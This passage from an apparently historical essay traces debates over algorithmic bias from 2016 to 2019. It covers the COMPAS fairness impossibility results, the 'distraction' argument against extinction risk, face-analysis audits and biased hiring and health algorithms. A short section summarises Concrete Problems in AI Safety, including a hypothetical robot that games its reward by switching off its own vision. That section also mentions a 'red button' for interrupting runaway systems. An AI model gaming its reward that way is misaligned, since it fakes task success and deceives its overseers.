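The PPV is the share of all higher-risk ratings that are correct, TP / (TP + FP). If it is 60 per cent, there are 40 wrong ratings for every 60 right ones. In general,

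FP / TP = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Substituting the two counts into this ratio and solving for FPR gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that software rates two groups of 1,000 people each, with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.4 in both. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend. The software correctly flags 300 of them and, because its PPV is 0.6, wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend. Its false positive rate (FPR) is therefore 40 per cent. In the second group the base rate is 0.3. The software correctly flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700 people, an FPR of about 17 per cent.

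A person who will not reoffend is thus more than twice as likely to get a bad rating in the group with the higher base rate, although a bad rating is equally likely to be correct in both groups. The group with the higher base rate has more correct bad ratings and therefore more wrong ones, and the wrong ones are spread over fewer people who will not reoffend. The Broward figures fit the same pattern. The identity gives a false positive rate of 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or about 45 per cent, for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or about 23 per cent, for white defendants.

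### A second proof, for scores

Chouldechova's identity applies to ratings with only two values. A month earlier, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, had proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They had downloaded the Florida data hoping to fix the problem, as Jon Kleinberg later told reporters.

They set three conditions that a fair score might meet:

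- *Calibration within groups*: of the people in either group with a score of 0.7, 70 per cent reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- *Balance for the negative class*: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or if it predicts every case perfectly. The proof starts from calibration. Ten people with a score of 0.7 hold seven points between them, and seven of them reoffend. Added up over a whole group, the points must equal the number of reoffenders. If x is the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do, then in a group with base rate p

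(1 − p)x + py = p

Balance requires x, the average score of people who don't reoffend, and y, the average score of people who do, to be the same in both groups. With a base rate of 0.5 the equation becomes x + y = 1, and with a base rate of 0.3 it becomes 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3. If x is 0.3, y must be 0.7 in the first group but 0.3 in the second, where reoffenders would then score no higher on average than anyone else. Both equations hold only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

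Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to judges and parole boards who estimate risk by instinct, as well as to software.

They concluded that, outside these special cases, people can criticise any set of risk scores "on the grounds of bias". In December ProPublica reported this work and three related papers under a stronger headline, *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say*. The mathematics shows only that at least one of these measures must differ between the groups. A designer who gives up equal PPVs can make both error rates equal, so an unequal error rate is inevitable only if the PPVs must be equal. The Wisconsin State Public Defender (2017) reposted the story under the same headline and told lawyers that it supported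 "a racial bias challenge to COMPAS". Northpointe could as easily have cited the theorem in its own defence. Wisconsin's Supreme Court had already allowed judges to consider the scores at sentencing, while noting the controversy.

### What a repair would cost

Chouldechova pointed out that to bring the false positive rate for Black defendants down to the white level while keeping both groups' PPVs at the white figure of 59 per cent, COMPAS would have to miss about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders instead of 28 per cent. She thought it better, at least in some cases, to let the PPVs differ, for instance by setting a different cut-off score for each group.

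She tried this on the Florida data, according to ProPublica. When errors were equally common in both groups, 59 per cent of the white defendants rated higher risk reoffended, as before, and the figure for Black defendants rose from 63 to 69 per cent. That October, Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro had proposed defining non-discrimination as equal error rates. Otherwise, Srebro said, one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" in the predictions.

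The effect of unequal error rates depends on what a higher-risk rating leads to. Chouldechova worked out the case in which people rated higher-risk get the longest sentence allowed and everyone else gets the shortest. Among defendants who do not reoffend, the average gap between Black and white defendants' sentences is then the difference between the longest and shortest sentences multiplied by the difference between the two groups' false positive rates. If a higher-risk rating added one year, the Broward error rates would make Black non-reoffenders serve about two and a half months longer on average than white ones. Where a higher rating brings treatment or job training, the same errors could be an advantage.

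Corbett-Davies and colleagues objected to adjusting the scores because it would mean giving white defendants higher scores than equally risky Black defendants, which they considered a breach of equal treatment. They preferred to change the consequences of a high score, a remedy that lies outside the software and that no one would have found through a fairness metric. For example, a court that replaced money bail with electronic monitoring would not jail anyone needlessly because of a wrong score.

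### Later checks of the data and the method

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the economist Barenstein identified a mistake in the Florida data that researchers had been using for three years. Anyone scored after 1 April 2014 could not have two full years of records by April 2016. The reporters had dropped such people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one. This left 998 too many reoffenders in the data and inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent.

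ProPublica's main accusation still held after the correction. The false positive rate did not change, because it depends only on people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rate barely changed. The PPV, on which Northpointe relied, was too high. Putting Barenstein's corrected base rate and the published error rates for all defendants into Chouldechova's identity lowers it from 61 per cent to about 52. On that estimate, about half of the people whom COMPAS rated higher risk reoffended within two years.

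ProPublica's regression held up less well. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct part of the secret COMPAS formula. They found signs that the score falls steeply with age among young adults and more slowly later, whereas Northpointe's documentation described a straight line. After subtracting this curve, they saw no necessary dependence on race. They accused the reporters of assuming a straight line too. The published regression actually sorted people into three age bands, but bands that wide could still have made some of the effect of age look like an effect of race. Because Northpointe had not released the formula, Rudin and colleagues could not confirm their reconstruction.

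Rudin and colleagues tested a model that used only age, and it was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, presumably because the Black defendants in the data were younger on average. Such a model would also have rated the 18-year-old Borden a higher risk than the 41-year-old Prater. Age may therefore explain part of the gap in error rates, though that would not make the unequal errors harmless. The researchers thought the argument over fairness was unproductive and wanted courts to use simple public formulas, which predict just as well and which defendants can check for mistakes.

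Another weakness of every figure in the dispute is that it relies on arrest records, and many people commit crimes without being caught. Chouldechova cited FBI figures that put the 2015 clearance rate at 46 per cent for violent crimes and 19.4 per cent for property crimes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues noted that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods may lead to more arrests for the same conduct.

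If 500 people in each of two groups of 1,000 commit another crime, and police catch 80 per cent of offenders in one group and 60 per cent in the other, the records will show base rates of 40 and 30 per cent. A score that matches those records perfectly would count as calibrated but still overstate the difference between the groups. All four quantities in the COMPAS dispute have this problem, which better arithmetic cannot solve.

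### One word, several measurements

After May 2016, anyone who could use a spreadsheet could download the Florida files, compute a racial gap and dispute the method. CUNY's *Case Study* is a teaching unit in which students do this. By 2019 the files were perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness, according to Barenstein. A county could measure this kind of bias from records it already held, and a programmer could reduce it by moving a cut-off. Kate Crawford soon cited the investigation in her argument that talk of extinction distracts from bias. Companies later built formulas for measuring such gaps into software toolkits.

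Whether COMPAS was biased, however, depended on the formula. Its false positive rate was 45 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for white ones, a bias against Black defendants. Its PPV was nearly equal for the two groups and slightly favoured Black defendants, because 41 per cent of the higher-risk ratings of white defendants turned out wrong, against 37 per cent for Black defendants. Another metric, statistical parity, ignores what people go on to do and compares only the share of each group that the software flags. COMPAS flagged 59 per cent of Black defendants and 35 per cent of white ones. Chouldechova thought statistical parity suited hiring or admissions better than crime prediction.

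These figures were easy to confuse, and ProPublica's reporters confused them. In July ProPublica wrote that COMPAS had misclassified 45 per cent of "black, higher risk defendants", but that was the share of Black non-reoffenders whom the software had flagged. Of the Black defendants it flagged, 37 per cent did not reoffend. In December ProPublica wrote that white defendants rated low-risk were far more likely to face new charges than Black defendants with the same rating. Its own table shows the reverse, with 29 per cent of low-risk white defendants facing new charges and 35 per cent of low-risk Black defendants. The Wisconsin State Public Defender repeated the December error to lawyers who might use it in court.

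Northpointe's idea of an unbiased test was close to the statistical one, in which predictions are right on average within each group. The reporters' idea was closer to civil-rights lawyers' concern that a neutral rule can burden one group more than another. Barocas and Selbst had warned in 2015 that an accurate model could do this, and the COMPAS figures provided a numerical example.

Some philosophers questioned whether all of these percentages measured fairness. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, objected that researchers who spoke of a trade-off had assumed that both sides of it mattered, and argued against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. The earlier example, in which the software wrongly flagged 200 of 500 people who did not reoffend, gives some support to that doubt. If 300 more people who did not reoffend joined the group and the software rated them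 all low risk, the false positive rate would fall from 40 to 25 per cent, but the 200 would be no better off.

Chouldechova wrote that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Someone still had to choose which errors mattered and what to do about them. Northpointe declined to comment on the new papers, and Broward County officials told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the scores.

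## 2016 to 2017: the argument that talk of extinction distracts from bias

In June 2016, a month after ProPublica's COMPAS investigation, the New York Times published *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* by Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of AI at Microsoft. She opened with Musk's and Bostrom's warnings of extinction, which she said had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. She called this "hand-wringing" a distraction from "the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". She wrote that developers were building sexism, racism and other discrimination into the algorithms that sort people into categories and choose which advertisements they see, and that this might already be making inequality worse at work, at home and in the courts.

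In 2015, Andrew Ng had called talk of killer robots a distraction from unemployment among truck drivers, but that unemployment was also a prediction. Crawford's example was a harm that had already begun, and ProPublica had just measured some of it.

In a tweet that the University of Pennsylvania account pennmkse passed on, she also described her article as being about race, gender and "why billionaires fear the rise of an AI apex predator". She presumably meant that very rich people have little to fear from a biased loan program, so they worry about an AI that could become more powerful than they are.

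Journalists soon drew the same contrast. Scientific American's *How a Machine Learns Prejudice*, written after the US election in November 2016, began by telling readers not to expect an army of robots. It said the algorithms that recommend films would probably be the ones that one day deny people a loan or lead the police to their neighbourhood.

### The article in *Nature*

In October 2016 Crawford made the case at greater length in *There Is a Blind Spot in AI Research*, an article written with Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. Both had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI between May and July. The summary printed above the article said that fears about the future were "distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems". Crawford and Calo wrote that hospitals, courts and employers were already using AI, but that there was no agreed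 method for assessing its lasting effects on people. They cited ProPublica's figures and a 2013 study in which Google searches for first names common among Black people were 25 per cent more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal-records checks.

They thought that people usually responded to such concerns in one of three ways, all valuable and none sufficient:

- *Deploy and comply*: companies follow the law and industry practice, and fix what causes a scandal. Google's change to its photo app was one example.
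- *Values in design*: designers ask likely users what they care about and build it in. Friedman and Nissenbaum had pioneered this approach. Crawford and Calo objected that it tends to assume that someone will build the system, so it gives little help in deciding whether anyone should.
- *Thought experiments*: people discuss imaginary cases, such as a superintelligence that destroys humanity or a driverless car that must choose whom to kill.

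They classified one piece of research on controlling AI, Google's proposal for a "red button", as company compliance. The button would let researchers interrupt a system that seemed to be getting out of control. For the proposal, they cited a paper co-written by Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

Crawford and Calo proposed a fourth approach, social-systems analysis, in which researchers from law, sociology, anthropology and other fields would study an AI system's effects on everyone, at every stage from the first idea to regulation. In Chicago, for example, police used an algorithm to list the people most likely to be involved in a shooting. A study had found that the list made those people more likely to be targeted by police and did not reduce crime. Crawford and Calo would have examined the history behind the police data and consulted the neighbourhoods concerned.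 They would also have asked whether the police used similar methods to predict which officers would misbehave.

Their other main example was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It recommended sending people with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so the program's records rarely showed them needing further care. The example involved no discrimination of the kind ProPublica had found, and it would have fitted just as well into a paper on AI accidents.

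The article is stronger evidence that researchers were neglecting deployed systems than that they did so out of fear of extinction. Crawford and Calo named no researcher or grant that had moved from studying deployed systems to studying extinction risk. They complained that enthusiasm led AI researchers to support the use of barely tested systems, and said that even the many who rejected the idea of runaway machine intelligence did this. Fear of extinction can hardly have distracted those researchers.

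Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute watched all four White House workshops and had the opposite complaint. In Conn (2016), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, she recalled that speaker after speaker insisted the talks should cover only short-term issues, then described problems of control, transparency and bias, which she thought mattered for advanced AI too. Conn's employer had a stake in the question, but her account suggests that the experts at the workshops were not preoccupied with extinction. Crawford and Calo had written that hypothetical cases dominated the *public* debate, so both accounts may be right.

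### Accidents become a research subject

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the best-known attempt to make AI safety ordinary engineering, appeared in the same month as Crawford's *Times* article. It dealt with *accidents*, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real AI systems. The six researchers, from Google Brain (one of Google's AI laboratories), OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, shared some of the critics' impatience with speculation. Announcing the paper on Google's research blog, Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative", and the paper argued that people could discuss accidents usefully without invoking superintelligence.

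The researchers illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- *Negative side effects*: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster and its goal does not mention vases.
- *Reward hacking*: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- *Scalable oversight*: the robot cannot ask about every object it finds, so it must learn from a few answers to throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones.
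- *Safe exploration*: while trying out ways to mop, the robot must not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- *Distributional shift*: the robot learned to clean offices and does something dangerous on a factory floor.

The vase and the switched-off camera are small versions of Bostrom's paper-clip machine. Dario Amodei, who had moved from Google to OpenAI by August, told Conn's programme that if a system more powerful than people had these problems, it would lead to some of Bostrom's scenarios. He said he was glad someone was thinking about those scenarios, but he preferred problems he could test today.

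"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treated fairness as a separate problem. Near the end of the paper, Amodei and colleagues listed related subjects, including privacy, security and how to make sure that machine-learning systems do not discriminate. They cited six works on discrimination, described research on all these subjects as urgent, and expected it to overlap with their own. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 agenda had left out discriminatory software.

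In practice the boundary was blurred. Amodei gave the Google Photos error as an example of distributional shift. He said the program had been trained mostly on pictures of white people, and that when given a darker face it should have detected that the input was unfamiliar and responded cautiously. Amodei had worked at Google, but he did not say how he knew what was in the training pictures. A check for unfamiliar input might well have prevented the insulting label.

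*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defines an accident as a harmful result that the designer did not expect. That does not cover COMPAS, because Northpointe regarded the software's uneven errors as natural and defended them. Better handling of unfamiliar inputs may not fix a hiring program that copies a manager's old preferences either, since the program may never meet an unfamiliar applicant. *Concrete Problems* was right to give fairness its own heading, because much discrimination happens when software works as its makers intended. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems with real cases and looked for aspects that the original scheme did not adequately address.

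Amodei said the paper had pleased nearly everyone. Oren Etzioni, a prominent sceptic of extinction risk, told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei's colleagues disagreed about which social effects of AI mattered most, but he had never met anyone who thought nobody should work on accidents or on unfairness.

### Musk against Zuckerberg

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in California that produced a list of AI principles, some about present systems and others about superintelligence. That summer Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". According to *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* (Vanian, 2017), Musk gave the governors an example he had also used in a documentary, in which an investment fund tells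 its AI to maximise the value of its portfolio, and the AI bets against consumer companies, buys shares in arms makers and starts a war.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said in a live broadcast that he did not understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called them "pretty irresponsible". According to International Business Times' *Billionaire bun fight*, his reason was that arguing against AI meant arguing against safer cars. On 25 July Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". That evening Zuckerberg posted about AI's promise for healthcare and driving, and mentioned a prize that a Facebook research paper had just won.

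Vanian's account of the quarrel does not mention bias, though Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, complained that he and others had failed to teach Musk about "real vs. imaginary dangers of AI". Domingos had written in a 2015 book, in a line that Crawford and Calo had quoted, that the real danger is that computers are too stupid and "they've already taken over the world".

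The episode gives some support to Crawford's complaint that talk of extinction distracts from bias, because a reader who followed it would have learned nothing about discriminatory software. It also shows that people who dismissed the risk of extinction did not necessarily care more about bias, since Zuckerberg dismissed it to defend AI's benefits.

### Google's "real safety question"

In October 2017 John Giannandrea, Google's head of AI, gave an interview before a company conference on people and AI. MIT Technology Review's *Forget Killer Robots* quoted him as saying that "the real safety question, if you want to call it that", was that systems given biased data will be biased. He wanted developers to be open about their training data and to search it for hidden biases, and said he would not trust a secret medical system whose data he did not know. He understood why people were concerned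 about superintelligence, but thought the subject had received "way too much airtime" and saw "no technological basis" for thinking it imminent.

The magazine's full headline was "Forget Killer Robots—Bias Is the Real AI Danger". That is stronger than what Giannandrea said, since a danger can be worth preparing for without being imminent. The article was more careful, and ranked bias above killer robots "at least for now".

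Sixteen months earlier, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper co-written by researchers at Giannandrea's own company, had defined safety as the prevention of accidents and listed fairness as a neighbouring subject. Giannandrea used "safety" to refer to the problem of biased data. In his usage, neither loss of control nor accidents such as the paper's example of a robot with a wet mop counted as the real safety question.

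*MIT Technology Review* noted that Giannandrea had good reason to raise the subject. Google was selling machine learning over the internet to many kinds of businesses, many without expert staff, and simpler tools could make bias more likely. The magazine thought these customers would need tutorials and software to find bias in their data. A company that sells AI can supply both, and can attribute bias largely to the customer's data.

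*Artificial Intelligence—With Very Real Biases* (Crawford, 2017), published the same month, began from a similar worry but asked for something else. Crawford compared AI to a city's water supply, which people take for granted until a disaster like the one in Flint, Michigan. She wrote that there were no established methods to test AI for "safety, fairness or effectiveness", and that private companies ran most of it in secret. She described recruitment software that compares the faces, words and gestures of job applicants on video with those of an employer's best staff. Accurate data would not stop such software from choosing people who resembled existing staff. She was launching the AI Now Institute at New York University with colleagues from universities and industry, so that lawyers, economists and social scientists could study such systems alongside engineers.

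A few months later she told Microsoft Research's podcast (2018) that there was "no quick technical fix to bias". She said that expecting different training data to solve the problem was tempting but ignored the social history the data came from.

A Chinese study that *Scientific American* had described is an example of what she meant. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a program on 1,856 photographs of faces, 730 of them of convicted criminals, and found that it could often pick out the criminals in photographs it had not seen. They had tried to avoid bias by using only young or middle-aged Chinese men without facial hair or scars. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a scientist at Google, objected that the labels still came from the courts, so if judges had been prejudiced about faces, the program would learn their prejudice even from photographs chosen this way.

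Crawford and Giannandrea agreed about secrecy, and he had his own reasons to distrust a "black box", but they differed over who should check systems and what might follow. He spoke of developers looking through their own data, while she wanted outsiders from many disciplines to examine systems before anyone used them on people. With Calo, she had also asked whether some systems should exist at all. Crawford also worked for Microsoft, so the dispute was not simply between universities and companies. But an executive who talked about bias as Giannandrea did could accept that the industry's products were biased while keeping the work of fixing them within the industry.

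Richard Socher, chief scientist of the business-software company Salesforce, went further in January 2018 in *Fear of an AI Apocalypse Is Distracting Us From the Real Task* (Socher, 2018). He called doomsday scenarios "compelling fictions" with no credible research behind them, and said they distracted people from biased data and the lack of diversity among AI developers. Unlike a robot uprising, he wrote, biased AI was "not a hypothetical risk". He cited a beauty contest whose AI judge preferred light-skinned contestants, and software that favoured European-American names on résumés. His remedies were openness about how companies collect data, human monitors for AI systems, and training for people whom the industry overlooked. He also thought AI could be less biased than its creators. He mentioned political leaders only once, in a phrase about "the right oversight".

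A year later, Socher (2019) repeated the contrast in *AI isn't dangerous, but human bias is*, written for the World Economic Forum. The forum's page now lists him as the founder of Recursive Superintelligence.

### Four claims and their answers

People who used the distraction argument made at least four claims: that the future danger is unreal, that it is less urgent than bias, that the people who warn of it are unrepresentative, and that it takes money and attention from present harms. Each can be true without the others. For example, someone could believe in the danger and still think newspapers gave it too much space. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Calo, 2017) contains all four claims within a few pages.

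Calo argued that the danger was not real, because nothing in current research showed a path to even the full intelligence of a lower mammal, and because a superintelligence would have no reason to seek domination unless someone programmed it to. He quoted Yann LeCun of Facebook as saying that computers do not have testosterone. He also found the paper-clip machine implausible, because it would have to be primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal and advanced enough to outwit all of humanity.

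Like Ng's remark about sentience, the point about testosterone misses Bostrom's argument. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell had answered objections of this kind a year earlier, in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the risk comes from releasing an optimising system more intelligent than the people who set its objectives. Calo's doubt about the paper-clip machine is harder to answer, though a chess program already pursues a single fixed goal with more skill than any human player, within one game. His claim that research was not heading toward general intelligence looks much weaker now than when he made it.

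The claim about urgency was more modest, and Giannandrea relied on it when he said that superintelligence was not imminent. Etzioni had tried to support it with a survey that asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive. Of those who replied, 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years", which he called beyond the foreseeable horizon, and he concluded that few experts saw a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell objected that his survey had not asked whether superintelligence was a threat. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" and was still worried. They added that 75 per cent of the respondents expected superintelligence eventually, and that nobody ignores climate change just because its worst effects are decades away. In his reply, Etzioni welcomed the use of data but did not answer the objection about his question.

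Bias was more urgent in the sense that it was already hurting people, which is a good reason to act on it quickly. But how much effort to spend on a later and larger danger also depends on how long it would take to prepare.

Crawford's joke about billionaires was part of the argument that the people warning about AI were unrepresentative. Calo made a similar point when he wrote that warnings came almost exclusively from people such as Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, who had not worked in AI. But his own essay includes evidence against this. A footnote names Russell as one of the few AI experts who shared Musk's worry, and Calo recalled hearing established computer scientists voice versions of it at several events. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, had listed others, including David McAllester, a machine-learning researcher whose work influenced the chess computer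 Deep Blue. People's backgrounds may well affect which dangers they notice, as Crawford suggested, but nobody can tell from those backgrounds whether a particular danger is real.

Calo thought the strongest argument against giving too much attention to the "AI apocalypse" was that it could distract policymakers and discourage investment in research on present harms. He called this possible result an "AI Policy Winter", a phrase he borrowed from Solon Barocas. He allowed that even a remote chance of catastrophe deserved some thought, and that deciding how much was a difficult policy question.

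Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, answered this claim a week after Socher's *Fortune* article. *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (Krakovna, 2018) discusses money, people and media attention in turn. She argued that donors such as Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project funded research on advanced AI because it interested them, and would not otherwise have given that money to work on bias. Her institute's first grants had also paid for some research on present economic and legal problems. She described the funding as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". She also argued that very few researchers had moved into long-term AI safety, and that people who cared most about social justice tended to choose algorithmic bias anyway.

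Krakovna gave no figures, and Calo gave none for lost investment. Krakovna's point about donors does not apply to governments, which might pay for both kinds of research from one budget. She largely agreed with the critics about media attention. She wrote that most articles about advanced AI had been alarmist pieces full of Terminators, which had led some researchers to reject a caricature of the risk. She would have been "very happy" if journalists had stopped writing about superintelligence and covered the safety and ethics of existing systems instead.

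## 2018 to 2019: audits, hiring tools and software to measure bias

Critics who wanted more attention for present harms soon had better evidence. When Google Photos labelled two Black people as gorillas in 2015, nobody outside the company knew how often its software failed on dark faces. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reported how often software from three other companies did.

### Gender Shades

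Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested programs that label a face in a photograph as male or female. Companies sold such programs to developers, who could build them into their own products.

Buolamwini and Gebru needed new pictures for their test because the usual collections consisted mostly of light-skinned people. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4 per cent of the people in one US government collection, so a program could fail on most of them and still score well overall. The researchers gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The study counted types I (lightest) to III as lighter and types IV to VI (darkest) as darker. The scale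 makes few distinctions among darker skin tones, because three of its six types can apply to people seen as white.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. Overall, the programs identified gender correctly about 88 to 94 per cent of the time. The table gives the share of each group that the programs labelled with the wrong gender. Its last column comes from a repeat of the test in August 2018.

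| Program | Lighter men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Some of the African portraits were worse photographs, which could have caused some of the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included people with lighter and darker skin. In that set, Microsoft's program made no mistakes on men or lighter women but mislabelled 24 per cent of the darker women. The researchers did not claim that dark skin was the whole cause. Face++ did very well on darker men, and the training pictures may also have lacked certain face shapes or styles of women's dress.

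On 19 December 2017, before making the results public, the researchers sent the companies the paper with the company names removed, much as security researchers warn a firm about a flaw before announcing it. IBM took 66 days to release a new version, Microsoft 189 and Megvii 190. The follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019), found that all three programs had improved most on darker women and that their overall error rates had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points.

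This was much easier to fix than COMPAS, the crime-prediction software. The conflict between fairness measures in the COMPAS dispute would disappear if predictions were perfect, but nobody can predict crime even almost perfectly. A program can come close when it sorts official portraits by gender, so Microsoft could improve its results for darker-skinned women without making them worse for anyone else.

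Buolamwini and Raji also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's program mislabelled 31.4 per cent of darker women, and the program from Kairos, a small firm, mislabelled 22.5 per cent. These results suggest that public naming had pushed the other three companies to act, but they do not prove it, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. The three named companies may also have tuned their programs to this kind of portrait, since the 2018 paper gave enough detail for anyone to rebuild the collection. IBM's own version of the test gave an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker women instead of 17.0, because IBM counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99 per cent.

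Labelling someone's gender is also a different task from identifying them, which is what the police want to do. In 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, tested 189 face recognition programs. When checking whether two pictures showed the same person, they wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, depending on the program.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

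In July 2015 Barocas and Selbst warned the US job-discrimination agency that software trained on past decisions could learn to reject graduates of women's colleges. Dastin (2018) reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, published by Reuters in October, that Amazon had found one of its own programs doing this at about the same time.

Five people familiar with the project told Dastin that a team at Amazon had been working since 2014 on programs to rate applicants from one to five stars. The programs were trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. They marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured résumés with verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often. Amazon's engineers removed the effect of the terms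 they had found, but could not be sure that the programs would not pick up other signs of an applicant's sex.

The report is weaker evidence than an audit because it contains no error rates and relies on anonymous sources. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Bias was only part of the reason Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The programs also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, almost at random.

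Nobody outside Amazon can tell whether any woman was turned down for a job because of the tool. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and other critics told Dastin that applicants might never know an employer had used such software, which would make it very hard to sue. The ACLU was then challenging a law under which prosecutors could charge researchers for testing whether hiring websites discriminated.

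### Cost as a stand-in for need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in *Science* in October 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial program that American hospitals used on millions of patients. Unlike most auditors, they had access to the program's inputs, scores and target, as well as the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital.

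The program helped choose patients for more care, such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The hospital automatically nominated everyone whose score was in the top 3 per cent. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

The program did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and hospitals treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need. Its cost forecasts were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, care went on to cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

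Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested several reasons, including difficulty getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes. If two patients are equally ill, but care costs $9,000 a year for the white patient and $7,200 for the Black patient, even a perfect forecast of cost will rank the white patient higher. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Because the score was close to unbiased, in the statistical sense, as an estimate of cost, it was biased as an estimate of need.

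To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the people at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation relied on hindsight about who was ill, and real forecasts did not come near that figure. When the researchers trained new programs on the same records, changing the target from total cost to the number of chronic conditions that flared up raised the Black share of the highest-risk group from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent.

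Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* noted that the study did not name the program or its maker. Morse, in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, identified the maker as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. Optum called the conclusions "misleading" because hospitals were also supposed to rely on doctors' judgement. But at the hospital in the study, doctors' judgement made little difference, as 19.2 per cent of enrolled patients were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if patients with the same scores had been chosen at random.

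The maker had already confirmed the problem. It repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

### Fairness toolkits

Companies were meanwhile writing software to find such gaps. Facebook announced Fairness Flow, a tool for its own staff, on 2 May 2018, and Quartz reported that Facebook first tested it on the program that matched job seekers with employers. IBM released a free toolkit, which *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) described that October. Google's equivalent, described in *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019), had a visual display that needed almost no programming.

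| Tool | What the user puts in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360 (IBM) | A table of records, the column that divides people into groups, the historically advantaged group, and the outcome that counts as good | 71 measures, most of them comparisons between groups, and nine methods for reducing the gaps |
| Fairness Flow (Facebook) | A program's predictions, the correct answers and each person's group | Performance for each group, and the number of examples from each |
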